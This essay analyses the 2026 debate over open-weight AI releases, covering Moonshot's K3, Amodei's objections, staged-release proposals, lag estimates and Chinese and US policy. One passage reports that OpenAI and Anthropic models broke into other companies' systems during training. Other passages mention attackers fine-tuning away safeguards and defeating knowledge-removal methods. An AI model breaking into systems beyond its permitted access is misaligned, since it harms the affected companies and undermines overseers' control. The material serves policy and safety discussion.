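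Moonshot's tests offer some support for the signatories. Its in-house programming test includes cybersecurity tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's security filter blocked 10 of the 80 tasks. Fable refused one and switched to a fallback on another 13. A security engineer whose legitimate work triggers such a filter has good reason to want a model without one. However, a developer can also solve this problem by offering vetted defenders less restricted access to a hosted model, without giving every attacker the same help.

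Biology is a harder case for the signatories. Amodei feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines, as a comparison. He did not claim that K3 was this capable, but wanted tests to determine whether a given model was.

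### Outside scrutiny

The signatories also argued that open weights may make AI safer because many researchers can examine a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. They warned that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders never detect. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The break-ins are good evidence that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, but they don't show that open weights would have helped, because they happened before there was a finished model to release.

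Access to weights clearly helps some research. Tse and colleagues note that some work on how models reason, and some on making them behave as intended, can't be done through an API. Testers can also attack an open-weight model with the same tools criminals would use. Amodei objected that finding faults doesn't necessarily make safeguards easier to build.

The comparison with open source software is weakest once someone has found a fault. If Moonshot publishes a safer version of K3, each person running the old one has to choose to replace it, and an attacker won't. Many products may also use the same open model, and Tse and colleagues warn that these could all fail in the same way.

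The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Such protections would come too late for weights people had already downloaded, as would Zuckerberg's plan to adjust after harmful examples appeared.

### Distillation and testing

The two sides were closer on distillation than their tone suggested. The signatories defended it as a normal way to improve and evaluate models, but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern and proposed targeted legal and commercial rules. Amodei said he favoured the same remedy. He argued that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so Chinese labs can use it to partly offset American chip controls. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the leading American models but not past them. The remaining problem is defining what is unlawful. Buying answers through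 thousands of fake accounts is an easy case, but training on answers that customers have posted online is a much harder one.

Amodei also proposed keeping advanced chips from China and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The same rules would apply to open and closed models, but in practice they might restrict open models more. If testers removed a model's safeguards and found that it could then help with a biological weapon, its developer might still offer it through a monitored service, but would find it hard to justify publishing the weights.

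His objection to a ban also applies to national testing rules. An American law can delay a release by Meta, but it can't stop a Chinese company from posting weights on a Chinese website. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests allowing models onto the American market only if they pass safety tests. Such a rule would affect companies that host or sell the models, but not a criminal with a private copy. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global and include China, which he thought possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. American sanctions could make such an agreement harder to reach. Analysts told CTV News that the threats against Chinese developers could wreck efforts to start talks on AI safety.

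### What each side stood to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheap alternatives threaten its income. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect companies like his, but said this had never been his goal. An Axios source claimed that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the government an idea for banning open models. The source named no labs in the report, so this is weak evidence against Amodei's denial.

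The signatories had at least as much money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs a large model, and it would lose customers under Amodei's proposal to keep chips from China. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers that smaller companies use to run open-weight models. Many of the other signatories build products on models they buy from other companies, so they gain when models get cheaper. OpenAI and Google had less obvious reasons to sign, because they depend on closed models as Anthropic does. But both had released open-weight models, and the letter did not commit anyone to release anything.

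These interests help explain who signed, but they are weak evidence about who was right. Amodei's argument about vaccines would be just as strong if a university researcher had made it, and so would the signatories' argument about dependence on a single supplier.

### Who can run K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot gives that number in its documentation, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), an outside study that includes K3 in a comparison of model designs, reports the same figure. The memory needed for the weights is:

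memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At one byte each, K3's weights would take up 2,800 gigabytes. Moonshot trained the model to work with most of its weights stored at four bits, or half a byte. Storing all of them that way would take 1,400 gigabytes. The file it published is 1,560 gigabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, which is plausible because four-bit formats also store scaling factors and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision.

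| How the weights are stored | Memory for the weights | Processors with 80 gigabytes each | Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One byte per parameter** | 2,800 gigabytes | 35 | 6 |
| **Half a byte per parameter** | 1,400 gigabytes | 18 | 3 |
| **As published** | 1,560 gigabytes | 20 | 4 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. By comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80-gigabyte processor.

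K3 has 896 groups of weights called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, along with some shared parts. It therefore computes with 104 billion parameters at a time, less than 4% of the total, which makes it much faster than if it used all its weights for every token. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts and all of them have to be quickly accessible.

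Moonshot's documentation on a Hugging Face site for Dell's customers lists one compatible machine, a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 processors. A server with eight of them has more than 2,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the published weights but not a version that uses one byte per parameter. A large hospital or university could buy such a server, but a school or small charity almost certainly couldn't. Serving many users at once takes more machines. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says the hardware needed to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars.

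### Who benefits from open weights

People who can't afford a server can still use K3 through a host. They can choose which host to use, but they don't get the privacy of running the model themselves.

The researchers David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker have argued that even the most open releases don't change who holds power. As Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, such releases don't democratise AI research and development, because that work still requires data centres and privileged access to hardware. Someone with K3's weights can therefore use and adapt it, but must wait for Moonshot or another rich company to train its successor. Lee and colleagues add that open source collaboration succeeds when the product is cheap to copy and run, which large models mostly aren't.

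K3 supports this argument in part. Companies that own large data centres are among the best placed to profit from hosting it, and several signed the letter. But the argument is stronger for training models than for using them. A customer who can choose between seven hosts is less dependent than one who can buy only from Anthropic, even if all seven rent their processors from a few cloud companies. Smaller open-weight models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer also run on a personal computer, though they are less capable.

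Plenty of evidence shows that people adopt open models, but who they are is less clear. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. She argued that wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. The count shows that many people modified Qwen, but one enthusiast can upload dozens of versions that nobody else uses.

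American companies also build products on Chinese models. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Tom Cotton's office named an Airbnb customer service chatbot that runs on Qwen and a Cursor coding agent based on Kimi. The office also cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Cotton was warning about these models, so he had a reason to choose a high figure, but the named products show that well-funded American firms benefit from Chinese releases.

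The study of r/LocalLLaMA by Lee and colleagues found that individual users wanted privacy, reliability, freedom from a company's restrictions, and a chance to experiment. Difficult, fragmented software put others off, as did the better performance of closed models in languages other than English. The posts studied end in January 2025, and the tools have probably improved since then. Still, most early benefits of open weights seem to go to people and companies with technical skill. Others benefit later, when someone turns the weights into a product they can use.

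### How far open models lag behind

The arguments for a ban and for relaxed rules both depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones. A common way to measure the lag is to take the best open model's score on a test and find when a closed model first reached that score. If an open model scores 60 in December and the first closed model to do so came out in September, the lag is three months.

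The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Hedlin reported. The research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months on 16 October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores collected by Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December he found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, by then the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

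| Date of estimate | Source | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | Epoch AI, as cited in *Beyond the Binary* | Several kinds of task | 5 to 22 months |
| **July 2026** | UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| **October 2026** | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| **December 2026** | Raschka | General benchmarks | About 3 months for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |

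The gap has narrowed since 2024, but the later figures don't show that it halved between October and December, because they measure different abilities. For example, K3 scored close to other leading models in ordinary programming, but when the British institute and its American counterpart tested it in July, they found it significantly worse at hacking. Raschka's figure also excludes the models that labs keep for internal use, so open models are further behind the best existing AI than behind the best AI on sale.

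A lag of several months gives defenders some time to repair software, but much less protection against a biological threat if Amodei is right that defences take years.

### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, proposed a middle course four days after Amodei's reply. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argued that a release decision depends on both the model and whether the rest of society is ready for it, so a model that is too risky today might become safe to release once others have strengthened their defences. A developer would begin with monitored API access or hosted fine-tuning, and would let vetted defenders work with the model. It would then widen access as far as the evidence supported, and no further.

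OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger models, all downloadable. Thinking Machines' stages instead change the kind of access to a single model, so the developer can stop or reverse the release until the last stage. Thinking Machines wanted the stages to move quickly, because defenders learn little of use from a model once attackers have better ones.

Thinking Machines had recently released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Before the release, it tested what the models knew about dangerous subjects and whether they could apply that knowledge, and four outside organisations looked for problems ranging from self-harm advice to sabotage by the model. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. It concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This was mainly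 a judgement of marginal risk, though the company also considered whether features such as image and audio input would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The proposal would be a stronger safeguard if someone other than the developer judged the evidence. Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning models, so it profits when people adopt open weights. Competitors can also ignore the proposal's stages. *Beyond the Binary*, which recommended a similar approach in 2025, warned that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

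The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people could use the model for harm. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and opened an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order is sensible, but Tse and colleagues are not neutral judges of it, because their framework is a joint project of Z.AI and Concordia AI.

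### The November framework

In their framework, published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release the weights of a green model with ordinary safety practices and documentation. They should stage or restrict the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one. They must consider modified versions of a model as well as the original.

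The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like a model developer's. They point out that the least capable attackers don't have to modify a model themselves. For K3, one well-funded team could remove the safeguards and post the modified model, which others could then download or rent from a careless host.

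The framework therefore sets a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a hosted model with monitoring and filters. It also favours protections built in during training. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because fine-tuning can't easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. A user can still supply that information in a prompt or let the model search the web for it. Methods for removing knowledge after training are weaker, and researchers have defeated leading methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

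Amodei mentioned a newer approach that Anthropic had worked on with the company AE Studio. Developers would train a model to keep certain capabilities in separate modules, then publish it without the dangerous modules. Tse and colleagues say research of this kind has been proven only at small scale. If it worked for large models, it would reduce the conflict between openness and safety more than any release procedure could.

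The framework has no formula for combining its four considerations, so developers must make an overall judgement. That is reasonable when the evidence is poor, but honest developers could disagree about which zone a model belongs in, and a dishonest one could pick whichever zone suits it. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones. This saves small developers work but, like marginal risk, sets no absolute limit on how dangerous a model can be.

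### China's position

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3. He called for China to encourage open source, and the first of his four views on AI was to "persist in openness and common benefit". Some observers took this as an endorsement of releasing weights whatever the risks. Webster disagrees, because Xi called for security and control in his second view and ended the speech by urging better safeguards against losing control of AI. The Chinese phrase for "open source and openness" also appeared in a 2017 government plan, before today's language models existed, so it covers more than weights.

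Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights but has not, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable for now. Webster gives several reasons why Beijing tolerates the releases. They win prestige, attract investors and talent, and undercut expensive American services. Moonshot and its rivals also have too few advanced chips to easily serve many users while training new models. If they publish the weights, companies abroad can serve those users on their own hardware. American chip controls may therefore encourage open releases, which some American officials want to restrict.

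Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop these releases, because the government closely monitors Chinese online platforms and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change Beijing's mind. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote the day after K3's launch that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model.

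Chinese officials had been discussing limits since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, open or closed. The restrictions in an unofficial proposal ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable models inside China.

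On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through papers or open source releases, and offers simplified licensing for open source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

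The exemption makes sense because neither China nor Moonshot can recall K3. It does not clearly protect future models, because their weights are not yet public. The draft could let officials examine each new release without affecting earlier ones. Foreign companies that build on Chinese models would keep the versions they have but might not get the next one.

### American policy up to December

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the US government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies how it planned to test the models. According to Xinhua, which cited American media, developers would voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. American open-weight models would be exempt at first, but might need testing later if they became much more capable.

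This exemption spared open-weight developers a burden, but it is odd as a safety measure, because nobody can recall released weights. The plan also did nothing about K3. The best defence of the exemption is that American open-weight models were then well behind the closed ones. That defence weakened in October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open.

The US government's support for open weights was also uneven. Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy was promoting American open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative.

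Hedlin wanted the government to go further and promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, paid only once they release models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggested that closed labs sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models. Anthropic would then be paid for a practice that officials accuse Moonshot of doing covertly, though the company might not want to help create cheaper competitors at any price.

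On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an agreement with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks later the government had still not published its testing framework, so a developer planning to release weights could not look up the rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system and said it was unclear which models it covered.

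Some members of Congress want much stricter limits. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. The bill has not become law. Sanders called for a pause again in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Such a law would bind American developers, but Moonshot could keep training and releasing models unless China also agreed to a pause.
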